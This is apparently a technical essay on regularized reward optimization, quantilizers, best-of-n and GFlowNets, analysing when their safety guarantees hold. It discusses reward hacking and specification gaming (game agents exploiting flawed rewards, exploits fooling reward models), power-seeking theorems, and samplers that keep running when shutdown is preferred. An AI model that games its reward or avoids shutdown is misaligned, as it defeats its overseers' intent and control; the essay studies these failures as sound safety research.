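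A tiny λ has a severe effect when scores vary continuously, but a much more limited one when a checker scores each answer 1 or 0. With these pass-or-fail scores, the optimum at λ = 0.001 just drops the wrong answers and keeps the original odds among the right ones. If the original model is right one time in a hundred, each right answer becomes about 100 times as likely, and the divergence from the original model is 4.6 nats. Lowering λ further has practically no effect because almost no probability remains on wrong answers.

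If one correct method was 15 times as likely as another before training, it remains 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of λ. *SAGE* (2026) describes the result as neglect of rare but valid solutions. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), training against a checker often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. At low λ, the optimum solves every training problem that the original model had any chance of solving, so it cannot explain the lower chance of success over many attempts on those problems. Either training did not reach the optimum, or the loss is on new problems, which the theorem does not cover.

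In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training also concentrated the model's answers more than the optimum would. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave either answer a score of 1 if the format was right. The optimum keeps the original model's odds between the two numbers. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer. This was usually 1, which the original model preferred, but a few runs ended on 2, and the formula for the optimum cannot explain those. I would therefore base the argument for concentration on their calculation and treat this experiment as evidence about training.

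In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) suggest how training could do this. They consider a policy that stores one adjustable number per outcome and improves its expected score by plain gradient ascent. Each number grows at a rate equal to the outcome's probability times its advantage, which is the outcome's score minus the current average. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, and two right answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, with wrong answers making up the rest. The average score is 0.6, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the first answer's number grows at a rate of 0.16 and the second's at only 0.08, so the gap between their probabilities widens even though the two answers are equally good.

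Adding entropy or KL regularization changes the objective, and the new objective has an optimum that keeps both right answers, so their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even with regularization goes too far. The advantage also shrinks toward zero as wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift between the two right answers. But when λ is tiny, the penalty pulls the policy back only weakly, and a real training run may stop long before the penalty has undone the drift.

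Their remedy is to divide each outcome's score by its current probability, so that outcomes are not favored for already being common. The policy then stops changing when its probabilities are proportional to the scores. On a two-dimensional grid, the distance from the proportional target was 0.003 with this change, compared with 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO because they ran it with an entropy bonus, which gives it a different optimum.

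GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the scores to make the optimum more varied. They pick a threshold for a good response and raise the scores of good but unlikely responses until all the good ones have equal probability in the optimum. With this change, many runs of the number task learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, one version of the method produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, and scored higher with a reward model it had not trained on. Both differences are a little under two standard errors, so the number task is the clearer evidence.

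None of these calculations covers training without a KL penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on training from human feedback, notes that learning from the model's own samples still favors solutions close to the original model without the penalty. But developers then can't use λ to calculate how far the finished model has moved, and would have to measure the divergence directly.

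## Does proportional sampling carry a quantilizer's safety guarantee?

Proportional sampling has a guarantee of the same kind only when the reward has a maximum, and the guarantee is useful only when that maximum is not far above the average reward under the base distribution. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards, so its guarantee does not depend on their size.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It ranks actions by reward, takes the best fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction with the base's relative odds. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top tenth. At q = 1 it copies the base, and as q approaches zero its choice approaches the best action the base can produce. With a uniform base over A, B, C and D, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 returns C and D half the time each. If an action's probability crosses the cutoff, the quantilizer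 includes only the part that fits, so with q = 0.625 it returns C and D with probability 0.4 each and B with probability 0.2.

Suppose that every action also has a hidden cost c(x), zero or more, for harm that the reward leaves out. The quantilizer never raises an action's probability above its base probability divided by q, so

E_π[c] = Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (π0(x)/q) c(x) = E_0[c]/q.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, its announcement of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Designers need a base distribution that rarely causes harm, such as a model of what a person would do, but they don't need to know what the hidden harm is. MIRI imagines an AI system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. If people would almost never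 do that, the quantilizer is very unlikely to do it either, however well the plan scores.

The converse also holds. A policy that satisfies the cost bound for every possible hidden cost must satisfy it when the cost is 1 on a single action x and 0 on all others, and the bound is then π(x) ≤ π0(x)/q. So the guarantee is equivalent to a cap of 1/q on the density ratio π(x)/π0(x). Among all policies under the cap, the one with the highest average reward gives each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the best, until the probabilities sum to 1. That policy is the quantilizer, and this is Taylor's optimality theorem.

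### The sampler's density ratio

The density ratio of a proportional sampler, as the previous section showed, is R(x)/E_0[R]. Its largest value is

R_max / E_0[R],

where R_max is the highest reward of any object that the base can return. The sampler therefore has a quantilizer's guarantee with q = E_0[R]/R_max. For the four objects and a uniform base, q is 2.5/4 = 0.625, and the sampler makes D 1.6 times as likely as the base does. If R has no upper bound, neither does the ratio, and the sampler has no guarantee for any q.

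The sampler gets less reward than a quantilizer with the same cap. With a cap of 1.6, the quantilizer's average reward is 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.2, and the sampler's is 3.0. Both return D 40 percent of the time, so they are equally exposed if D's reward is a mistake. The sampler's average is lower because it returns A 10 percent of the time, while the quantilizer never does.

A designer chooses a quantilizer's q directly, but the sampler's equivalent q depends on the rewards, and a single extreme reward can make it tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, of which 999 have reward 1 and the last is an exploit, meaning it scores well because of an error in the reward.

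| Reward of the exploit | Proportional sampler picks it | Density ratio | 10% quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.11% | 1.1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 9.9 | 1% |
| 111 | 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 999 | 50% | 500 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 999 | 1% |

A maximizer picks the exploit every time in every row. When the reward error is small, the sampler is safer than the quantilizer, because it raises the exploit's probability only in proportion to the error. The quantilizer picks the exploit ten times as often as the base does, however small the exploit's lead. For exploit rewards above about 10, the sampler is less safe than the quantilizer, and at a million it behaves almost like a maximizer.

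Capping every reward at 10 keeps the sampler at or below 0.99 percent, about the same as the quantilizer. But the cap also hides real differences among excellent actions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits can be extreme. Clipping them would remove the agent's reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

Estimating the ratio by sampling from the base can't replace a cap. In the example, 1,000 draws miss the exploit 37 percent of the time. Every reward in such a sample is 1, so the estimated ratio is also 1, the best possible value. The average reward is fairly easy to estimate from samples when rewards vary little, but the maximum may belong to an action that was never drawn.

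Ranks give a more flexible fix than a cap. Replace each score with its percentile under the base, from 0 to 1, and sample with weights π0(x) exp(percentile/λ). If ties are rare, the percentiles are uniform under the base, and the density ratio is at most

1 / ( λ (1 − exp(−1/λ)) ),

which is close to 1/λ when λ is small. At λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, the same as for a 10 percent quantilizer, no matter how far the exploit's raw score exceeds the others. This sampler's average percentile is 0.90, against 0.95 for the quantilizer. The price of the fix is that the sampler no longer uses the ratios of the original rewards.

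Pass-or-fail scores need no such fix. Their low-temperature optimum only removes the failing answers, so it is exactly a quantilizer with q equal to the base model's pass rate. The guarantee weakens as q shrinks, so it is very weak on a question the base model almost never gets right.

### What the guarantee assumes

Carey (2019) examines when quantilization is the best choice in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He splits an action's true value into an explicit reward U, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer left out. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution. He assumes that the demonstrators' average implicit reward is at least −k, since people who forget to write down a danger should still usually avoid it.

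If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's true value averages at least E[U] − k/q, where E[U] is its own average explicit reward. No policy with the same largest density ratio can guarantee more. If actions may also have hidden benefits of up to b, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1)b, which is 45 points when q = 0.1 and b = 5. It falls because the demonstrators may cause serious harm in some cases and make up for it in others, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

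If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has a guarantee. Suppose the half of the actions with the lower explicit reward each have a hidden value of plus one million, and the other half minus one million. The demonstrators average a hidden value of zero, while a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always gets minus one million because it samples only from the higher-reward half. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, either pure optimization or pure imitation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between has a worse one. The proportional sampler's guarantee has the same form, so it also needs the assumption that hidden effects are mostly harmful.

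Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor explicit rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, an agent rewarded for points in video pinball trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the true score penalized. In the third, a driving task, the agent stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish line. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring demonstrations, beat the reinforcement learning agents in all three games.

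Plain imitation was harder to beat. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game of the three in which the hidden reward had an upper limit, and so the one where the theory predicted success. A trained quantilizer only approximates the policy that the theorem describes, and results from three small games are not enough to tell whether approximation error or a failure of the theorem's assumptions explains the mismatch.

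Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. A cap of 1/q on each decision allows a factor of (1/q)^n over n decisions, which is ten billion for ten decisions at q = 0.1. This matters when individually harmless actions cause harm in combination. A sampler with a ratio of 1.6 per decision can make a particular sequence of ten decisions up to 110 times as likely. One remedy is to treat the whole sequence as a single object, as the soft Bellman recursion with a fixed base does when the environment is deterministic. The largest ratio for a sequence is then R_max/E_0[R], where R is the reward of the whole sequence.

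### A KL limit is weaker than a ratio cap

Any policy under a ratio cap of 1/q has a KL divergence from the base of at most log(1/q), because the divergence is an average of log ratios, none of which exceeds log(1/q). But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio cap, because a rare event can become vastly more likely while adding little to the divergence.

The table is for an event with a base probability of one in a million. It compares the highest probability that any policy within a KL limit can give the event with the highest that a quantilizer with the same divergence can give it.

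| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability under the KL limit | Highest probability under a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 4.6 (q = 1%) | 38% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |

The middle column is a worst case, but optimization can produce it. If the event is an exploit and all other outcomes share a single lower score, the policy with the highest average score within the KL limit is the one in that column. At 1 nat, that policy makes the event about 95,000 times as likely as under the base, while a quantilizer can make it at most 2.7 times as likely.

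A measured divergence is therefore not a safety guarantee by itself. A fine-tuned model that is 10 nats from the original may now usually do something that the original almost never did.

### The hidden costs that a KL penalty does cover

A KL penalty also has a worst-case guarantee, but for a different set of hidden costs. Put c in place of r in the Donsker–Varadhan formula and rearrange:

E_π[c] ≤ λ KL(π‖π0) + λ log E_0[exp(c/λ)].

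If E_0[exp(c/λ)] is at most 1, the last term is at most zero, so the average hidden cost is at most λ KL(π‖π0). The cost c(x) = λ log(π(x)/π0(x)) reaches this limit exactly, and it satisfies the condition because the average of π(x)/π0(x) under the base is 1. Therefore

E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π0) = the lowest value of E_π[r − c] over all c with E_0[exp(c/λ)] ≤ 1.

The policy that maximizes the left side is the one with the best worst case on the right. Regularized optimization is the same problem as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and then subtracts costs from the reward, within a budget.

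Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general form of this result. A policy that is optimal for a regularized objective is also optimal, without regularization, for some worst-case reward. With an entropy bonus, the adversary choosing that reward faces a penalty that grows exponentially with how much it lowers a reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which changes the adversary can make, including the condition above for a KL penalty. A larger λ allows larger changes, so stronger regularization makes the policy more robust but lowers its guaranteed value.

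For the four objects with a uniform base and λ = 1, the worst-case costs are −0.916, −0.223, 0.182 and 0.470. Subtracting them from the log-rewards leaves 0.916 for every object. In terms of reward, the adversary lowers D from 4 to 2.5, raises A from 1 to 2.5, and moves the other two to 2.5 as well, which leaves no reason to prefer one object over another. Brekelmans and colleagues note that this indifference is a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. They confirmed it on a small grid world, where the adversary penalized steps toward the goal and rewarded steps toward the water.

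The sampler is therefore protected if D is worth only 2.5 when its reward is 4, but not if D is worthless. A worthless D has a true reward of zero, so its log-reward is minus infinity. That corresponds to an infinite cost on D, which breaks the condition.

The condition also leaves rare disasters outside the guarantee. If an action has base probability p, the condition requires p exp(c/λ) to be at most 1, so the action's hidden cost c can be at most λ log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million action, this limit is 13.8 at λ = 1 and 1.4 at λ = 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000. A 10 percent quantilizer makes the action at most 10 times as likely, which limits the catastrophe's average cost to 1,000 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.01.

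An entropy bonus has the same optimum as a KL penalty toward a uniform base, but it puts a different condition on the adversary. The bonus adds a constant λ log n to the objective, where n is the number of actions, so the sum of exp(c/λ), rather than its average, must be at most 1. An adversary that changes nothing breaks this condition, because the sum is then n. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, this is why plots in earlier work had suggested that entropy regularization is not robust even to the reward used in training. Subtracting the constant from the objective restores the condition on the average, which an unchanged reward satisfies.

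The quantilizer also solves a maximization problem, with a cap on the density ratio in place of the KL penalty. (Whether that makes it an optimizer in a worrying sense is a question for the next section.) Its adversary can choose any non-negative cost whose average under the base is at most k, and it does most damage by loading everything onto the action with the largest ratio. The guaranteed value of a policy is then its average reward minus k times its largest ratio. With k = 0.5 and a uniform base over the four objects:

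| Policy | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Proportional sampler | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Always D | 4.0 | 4 | 2.0 |

So a KL penalty suits a designer who expects moderate errors spread over many actions, and a ratio cap suits one who expects harm that is rare under the base distribution but may be extreme. Fears about powerful AI systems are mostly about the second kind of error.

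### When the error in the reward has a heavy tail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* studies a reward model whose score is the sum of true utility and an error. The outcome depends on whether the score has a heavy tail under the base, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. If it does, some policies have an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence from the base as close to zero as we like.

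Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the base policy, so it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁴, and otherwise copies the base, gains at least about 100 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the base is only 0.003 nats, even though it makes scores above a million 10¹⁴ times as likely. If the extreme scores come from error, true utility barely changes.

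These scores serve as the log-reward in the regularized objective. If their tail is heavy, Z (the average of exp(r/λ) under the base) is infinite at every temperature, so no Boltzmann policy exists. Real language models have finitely many responses, so Z is technically finite, but the paper treats a tail as heavy in effect if it behaves like a heavy tail over the range the model can reach.

A light tail helps if the error is also independent of true utility. The weight exp((utility + error)/λ) then splits into a utility factor and an error factor, so the optimal policy favors high utility exactly as strongly as it would with no error. Lowering λ raises true utility without limit if utility has no upper bound and Z stays finite.

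Independence is a strong assumption. In one counterexample from the paper, true utility is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The error is zero when utility is beyond ±1, and otherwise normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The score is correct on average at every level of utility. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to zero.

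The paper also analyzes selection by threshold, in which an agent picks at random among actions whose score exceeds t. This rule is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as t rises. If the error is independent with a sufficiently heavy tail, the average utility of the selected actions returns to the base average. A ratio cap therefore doesn't make a bad score useful, but at a fixed q it still limits how much a hidden cost can grow, unlike a KL limit.

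Tests of two open reward models found mostly light tails. For example, the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. A search for adversarial text also found no way to raise the average score much while staying close to the original model. A policy that used the best text found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and gain only about 0.02 points of average score. Both reward models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Earlier experiments had still found that true quality falls when developers optimize too hard against a reward model. Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility cannot explain this. The paper suggests that in practice errors depend on utility, and concludes that the KL penalty alone does not account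 for the success of training on human feedback.

### Best-of-n and its softer version

Developers can also select good responses without further training by using best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A response can be picked only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of being picked is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has a quantilizer's guarantee with q = 1/n. With n = 10, the average percentile of the chosen response is 0.91, compared with 0.95 for a 10 percent quantilizer, which has the same tenfold limit on probability.

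The cap does not prevent reward hacking, in which responses score high at the expense of true quality. Suppose the top 1 percent of responses by score are exploits with quality 0, and every other response has a true quality equal to its score percentile, written as a fraction. The average quality is 0.49 with one draw. It rises to 0.81 with 9 or 10 draws, then falls to 0.36 with 100, because the method picks an exploit 63 percent of the time.

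In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that this is one of only four possible patterns for best-of-n and similar methods. As selection gets stronger, average true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem does not determine which pattern a given reward model will produce.

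The result also applies to the Boltzmann policy as its temperature varies, so sampling in proportion to exp(score/λ) can show the same rise and fall. Khalaf and colleagues propose stopping at the peak, which their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. This works for errors common enough to appear in the set, but a one-in-a-million exploit probably won't.

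Soft best-of-n draws one of the n responses at random, with weights exp(score/λ), instead of always taking the top one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the rule by adding an entropy bonus to the choice among the n candidates, which is the same theorem as before on a smaller set. For scores between 0 and 1, they show that the KL divergence from the original model is at most the logarithm of

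n / ( 1 + (n − 1) exp(−1/λ) ).

By the same argument, this expression caps the density ratio. With n = 100 and λ = 0.5, the cap is 6.9, compared with 100 for ordinary best-of-n. Softening the choice therefore strengthens the guarantee against rare harms and reduces the divergence.

In an experiment by Aminian and colleagues, a language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and another model judged how harmless the answers were. With a strong reward model, larger n improved the answers. With a weak one, ordinary best-of-n gave worse answers at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced this decline. The effect was small, since the scores with the weak reward model all lay between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Aminian and colleagues also derive limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy. The limit for soft best-of-n can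 be lower when the reward model is wrong, but ordinary best-of-n has the lower limit when the reward model is accurate.

### Do GFlowNets avoid reward hacking?

In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a GFlowNet loss to remove unwanted concepts, such as nudity or a company's logo, from image generators. They write that GFlowNets "avoid the reward hacking and potential mode collapse" because they give higher probability to paths that lead to high reward. But an exploit has high reward, so by this argument a GFlowNet would favor it. If the exploit in the example with 1,000 actions has a reward of a million, a perfectly trained GFlowNet picks it 99.9 percent of the time.

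Their experiments do not support the claim either. Training with detailed balance and a reward model became unstable and eventually collapsed, though this was not necessarily reward hacking. Trajectory balance with a reward model worked better. Kusumba and colleagues' final method drops the reward model and gives the same constant reward to every image path generated from a safe prompt, so the model learns to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to the safe one. If this method resists reward hacking, it does so because it has no learned reward to exploit. It had fewer failures than trajectory balance with a reward model on two of three tests with unsafe prompts (0.00 against 2.53, and 0.60 against 1.7) and slightly more on the third (2.8 against 2.1).

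The weaker claim, that proportional sampling counters mode collapse, is better supported. Zhu and colleagues make it for language models, and argue that an ordinary entropy bonus has little influence on answers of more than 8,000 tokens. Diversity gives some protection against exploits. If an exploit is one of 100 equally rewarded outcomes, a maximizer may return it every time, while a proportional sampler returns it about 1 percent of the time. This protection disappears when the exploit's reward is far higher than the others.

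GFlowNets often have no explicit base distribution, in which case we compare them with a uniform draw over all possible objects. A quantilizer's guarantee is reassuring when the base imitates careful people, but a sampler that is at most ten times as harmful as a uniform draw over all computer programs or all molecules may not be safe enough.

Finally, the ratio bound applies to an exact sampler, and a trained GFlowNet is only an approximation. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* examines whether a small balance loss makes the sampler accurate, and cites a 2026 result that requires the error to be uniformly small. For trajectory balance, a uniform limit on the error also limits the density ratio. If the logarithms of the two sides differ by at most ε on every path, no object is more than exp(2ε) times as likely as it should be, which is an excess of at most about 22 percent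 at ε = 0.1. But training normally measures the average loss over the paths it samples, which can be tiny even when the error on a rare path is huge. To rely on the guarantee, a developer would need to limit the error on paths that training has never visited, which may include the exploits.

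## Is a proportional sampler an optimizer under another name?

A proportional sampler is an optimizer in the mathematical sense, but so is a loaded coin. The theorem therefore cannot show that a sampler is dangerous in the way people fear optimizers are. Whether a particular system is dangerous in this way depends more on how closely its behavior follows a reward that someone else chooses, and on whether it samples plans or theories.

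### Every policy is the optimum of something

A coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time is a perfect proportional sampler if we give heads a reward of 0.7 and tails a reward of 0.3. It is therefore the only policy that maximizes expected log-reward plus entropy. We can do the same for any policy π by setting R(x) = π(x). Z is then 1, so the highest possible score is log Z = 0, and only π achieves it. So we learn nothing about a system by calling it the optimum of a regularized objective, unless we had some other reason to choose that reward.

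Plain reward maximization has the same problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any environment, some reward makes that policy optimal. Under the reward in the proof, a policy is optimal if it avoids every action that the original policy never takes. The original policy is therefore the only optimum if it is deterministic. But if it gives every action some probability, every policy is optimal and the result is trivial. The entropy-regularized version is stronger because it recovers the original policy's exact probabilities.

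Behavior also does not determine the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) represents deterministic behavior as the uniquely optimal solution to a control problem, and notes that many very different control problems may fit the same behavior.

Something can be an optimum without being a worrying optimizer. The air in a room minimizes its free energy, and Bayes' rule gives the solution to an optimization problem, but neither is a reason to worry.

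The description is informative when we know the reward before we see the behavior. We inferred the coin's reward from its probabilities, so we can't use it to predict anything new. Chemists who train a molecule sampler choose the reward in advance, so they can use it to predict which of an enormous number of molecules the sampler is more likely to produce.

### A maximizer can produce the same samples

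The probabilities of a system's outputs do not reveal how the system chooses them. A maximizer becomes an exact proportional sampler if it adds random noise to each log-reward before it takes the maximum. The noise for each object is

G = −log(−log U),

where U is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each object. Statisticians call the distribution of G the Gumbel distribution, and the method is the Gumbel-max trick. One draw for the four objects with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 might look like this:

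| Object | Log-reward | U | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 2.250 | 2.250 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.367 | 1.060 |
| C | 1.099 | 0.3 | −0.186 | 0.913 |
| D | 1.386 | 0.6 | 0.672 | 2.058 |

A has the highest total, so the system returns A this time. Over many draws, it returns A 10 percent of the time and D 40 percent, the same rates as the proportional sampler.

To see why, take exp(−total) for each object, which equals (−log U)/R(x). This is a random waiting time for an event that happens on average R(x) times per hour, so the highest total gives the shortest wait. The trick is like setting up four bells that ring at random, on average 1, 2, 3 and 4 times per hour, and returning the object whose bell rings first. On average, four of every ten rings come from D's bell, so it rings first with probability 0.4.

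According to *A\* Sampling* (2014), the winning total also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. In the example it averages 2.303 + 0.577 = 2.880, where 0.577 is the mean of the noise. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the scale of the noise sets the temperature. Multiplying the noise by λ gives samples in proportion to R(x)^(1/λ), and removing the noise gives the ordinary maximizer.

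Economists use the same mathematics to model people's choices. In the random utility framework that Daniel McFadden pioneered, each person picks the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a base utility and a random shock. If the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(base utility). A group of people who each maximize their own utility, but whose tastes vary, can therefore produce the same distribution of choices as a single proportional sampler. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) extends the result to other shock distributions, for which the choice probabilities maximize average base utility plus a generalized entropy.

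We can learn more about a system from a series of choices than from a single choice. Suppose a system draws its noise once and keeps it for ten decisions. It returns the same object every time, so it returns D ten times in a row with probability 0.4. A system that draws fresh noise for each decision does so with probability 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. The two systems have the same probabilities on any single decision, but the one with fixed noise returns the same object as consistently as a maximizer would. A safety argument that relies on randomness therefore has to specify how often the system redraws its noise.

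### What happens when the reward changes

The best reason to call a proportional sampler an optimizer is that people can use it to get what they want by changing the reward they give it. This distinguishes it from a loaded coin, whose bias is fixed. If we swap the rewards of A and D, for example, the sampler starts returning A 40 percent of the time and D only 10 percent.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this flexibility is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, roughly meaning a tendency to reach states that keep many options open. They call a rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever the rule favors the first set, reshuffling the same reward values among the outcomes can make it favor the second.

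Their simplest example is a moment in Pac-Man with three possible endings: the player dies at once, ends up with a cherry, or ends up with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and a maximizer stays alive in four of them. A Boltzmann policy at temperature 1, with utility as its log-reward, survives with probability at least 0.993 in the same four cases. In the other two, where death has the highest utility, it survives with probability 0.007. In the general theorem, one set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set. For every reshuffling that makes the decision rule favor the smaller set, at least n make it favor the larger one.

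The theorem covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. These rules include maximizing, minimizing, Boltzmann policies at any positive temperature, choosing the best of several uniform draws, choosing at random among all options above a threshold, and quantilizing from a uniform base. Proportional sampling from a uniform base is also one of them, so giving up maximization does not by itself remove the tendency.

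The theorem does not cover a sampler whose base distribution is not uniform, because its choices depend on more than expected utility. Suppose the base in the Pac-Man example gives death a probability of 0.99 and each fruit 0.005. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the sampler favors survival in only two of the six assignments. With utilities of 1, 2 and 3, it never favors survival, and it dies 97.5 percent of the time even when death has the lowest utility. Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty uses a base that is far from uniform, so the theorem does not apply directly. Whether such a model is retargetable depends on how the spread of its rewards compares with how unevenly the base distributes probability.

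The word "power-seeking" also suggests more than the theorem proves. A rule that picks one of the three endings uniformly, regardless of reward, survives two thirds of the time, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable too. The tendency arises because there are more ways to be alive than dead, and it doesn't require the rule to pursue anything. The theorem also gives every reshuffling of the rewards the same weight, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world. They worry less about a system people can retarget only over its immediate actions than about one people can retarget over final outcomes.

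Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the first room contains a key, and a nearby room contains a sword. If a learning algorithm can explore that far, raising the reward for the sword above the reward for the key makes the trained player leave the first room. An older algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave, so no change in the reward can make it go to the sword. Similarly, no reward can direct a trained GFlowNet to a region that it never discovered in training. If Turner and Tadepalli are right, real samplers will fit the label "optimizer" better as training improves.

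### A sampler that should shut down

The same counting can work against a designer who wants a system to switch itself off. Suppose the base is uniform over 1,000 possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown. The table compares three rules as the reward for shutdown rises relative to the reward for each other outcome. When rewards tie, the maximizer and the quantilizer choose at random.

| Shutdown's reward relative to each other outcome | Maximizer shuts down | Proportional sampler shuts down | 10% quantilizer shuts down |
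|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 999 | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 98,901 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

A maximizer shuts down if shutdown has even slightly more reward than every alternative. With 999 alternatives, a proportional sampler keeps running half the time even when shutdown has 999 times the reward of each, because the alternatives together have the same total reward. The quantilizer does even worse, because its guarantee caps how much it can raise the probability of any outcome above the base distribution, including shutdown. Spreading probability over many outcomes can therefore weaken a preference for safe outcomes as well as dangerous ones.

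Lowering the temperature makes the sampler shut down more often. At λ = 0.1, it shuts down half the time even if the reward for doing so is only twice as high as the others. But a lower temperature also makes the sampler return exploits more often, so a designer can't use it to strengthen only the good preferences.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. If the list has just two entries, "shut down" and "keep running", with equal rewards, the sampler shuts down half the time instead of once in a thousand. This choice would not affect a maximizer with a strict preference. The better remedy is a base distribution that makes shutdown likely. If the base gives shutdown a probability of 0.5, a reward for shutdown 999 times as high as for the other outcomes makes the sampler shut down 99.9 percent of the time.

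Repeated chances also make shutdown more likely. If a system makes the choice every minute, with a 50 percent chance of shutting down each time, it has a 99.9 percent chance of shutting down within ten minutes. Whether that is soon enough depends on what it does before shutting down.

### Measuring how goal-directed a sampler is

We can treat being an optimizer as a matter of degree and measure how much a system behaves like one. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. For a single decision, they take a possible utility function and choose the temperature at which its Boltzmann policy best predicts the system's choices. The system's score is the average log-probability this policy assigns to those choices, minus the average log-probability under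 a uniform guess.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best Boltzmann policy gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a uniform guess. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

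Suppose we apply the measure to a proportional sampler, with log-reward as the utility. The Boltzmann policy that best predicts the sampler is the sampler itself, so its score is log n minus its entropy, where n is the number of objects. This is its KL divergence from a uniform draw. For the four objects, the sampler scores 0.106 nats and the maximizer scores 1.386. By this measure, the sampler is more goal-directed the further the reward moves it from uniform choice, and its score can range from near zero to almost as high as a maximizer's.

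The score depends on which variables the utility can include. A coin that lands on "left" 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, the same as the mouse, if the utility can depend on the coin's own result. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness toward other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the coin steered the mouse, the mouse would reach the cheese only half the time, and the score would be zero. The mouse scores higher because its movements change with the position of the cheese.

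For the same reason, they do not expect to learn much from measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text. The meaning of a molecule sampler's score likewise depends on whether the target is the list of molecules it outputs or patients' recovery. A system scores zero on any target it cannot affect.

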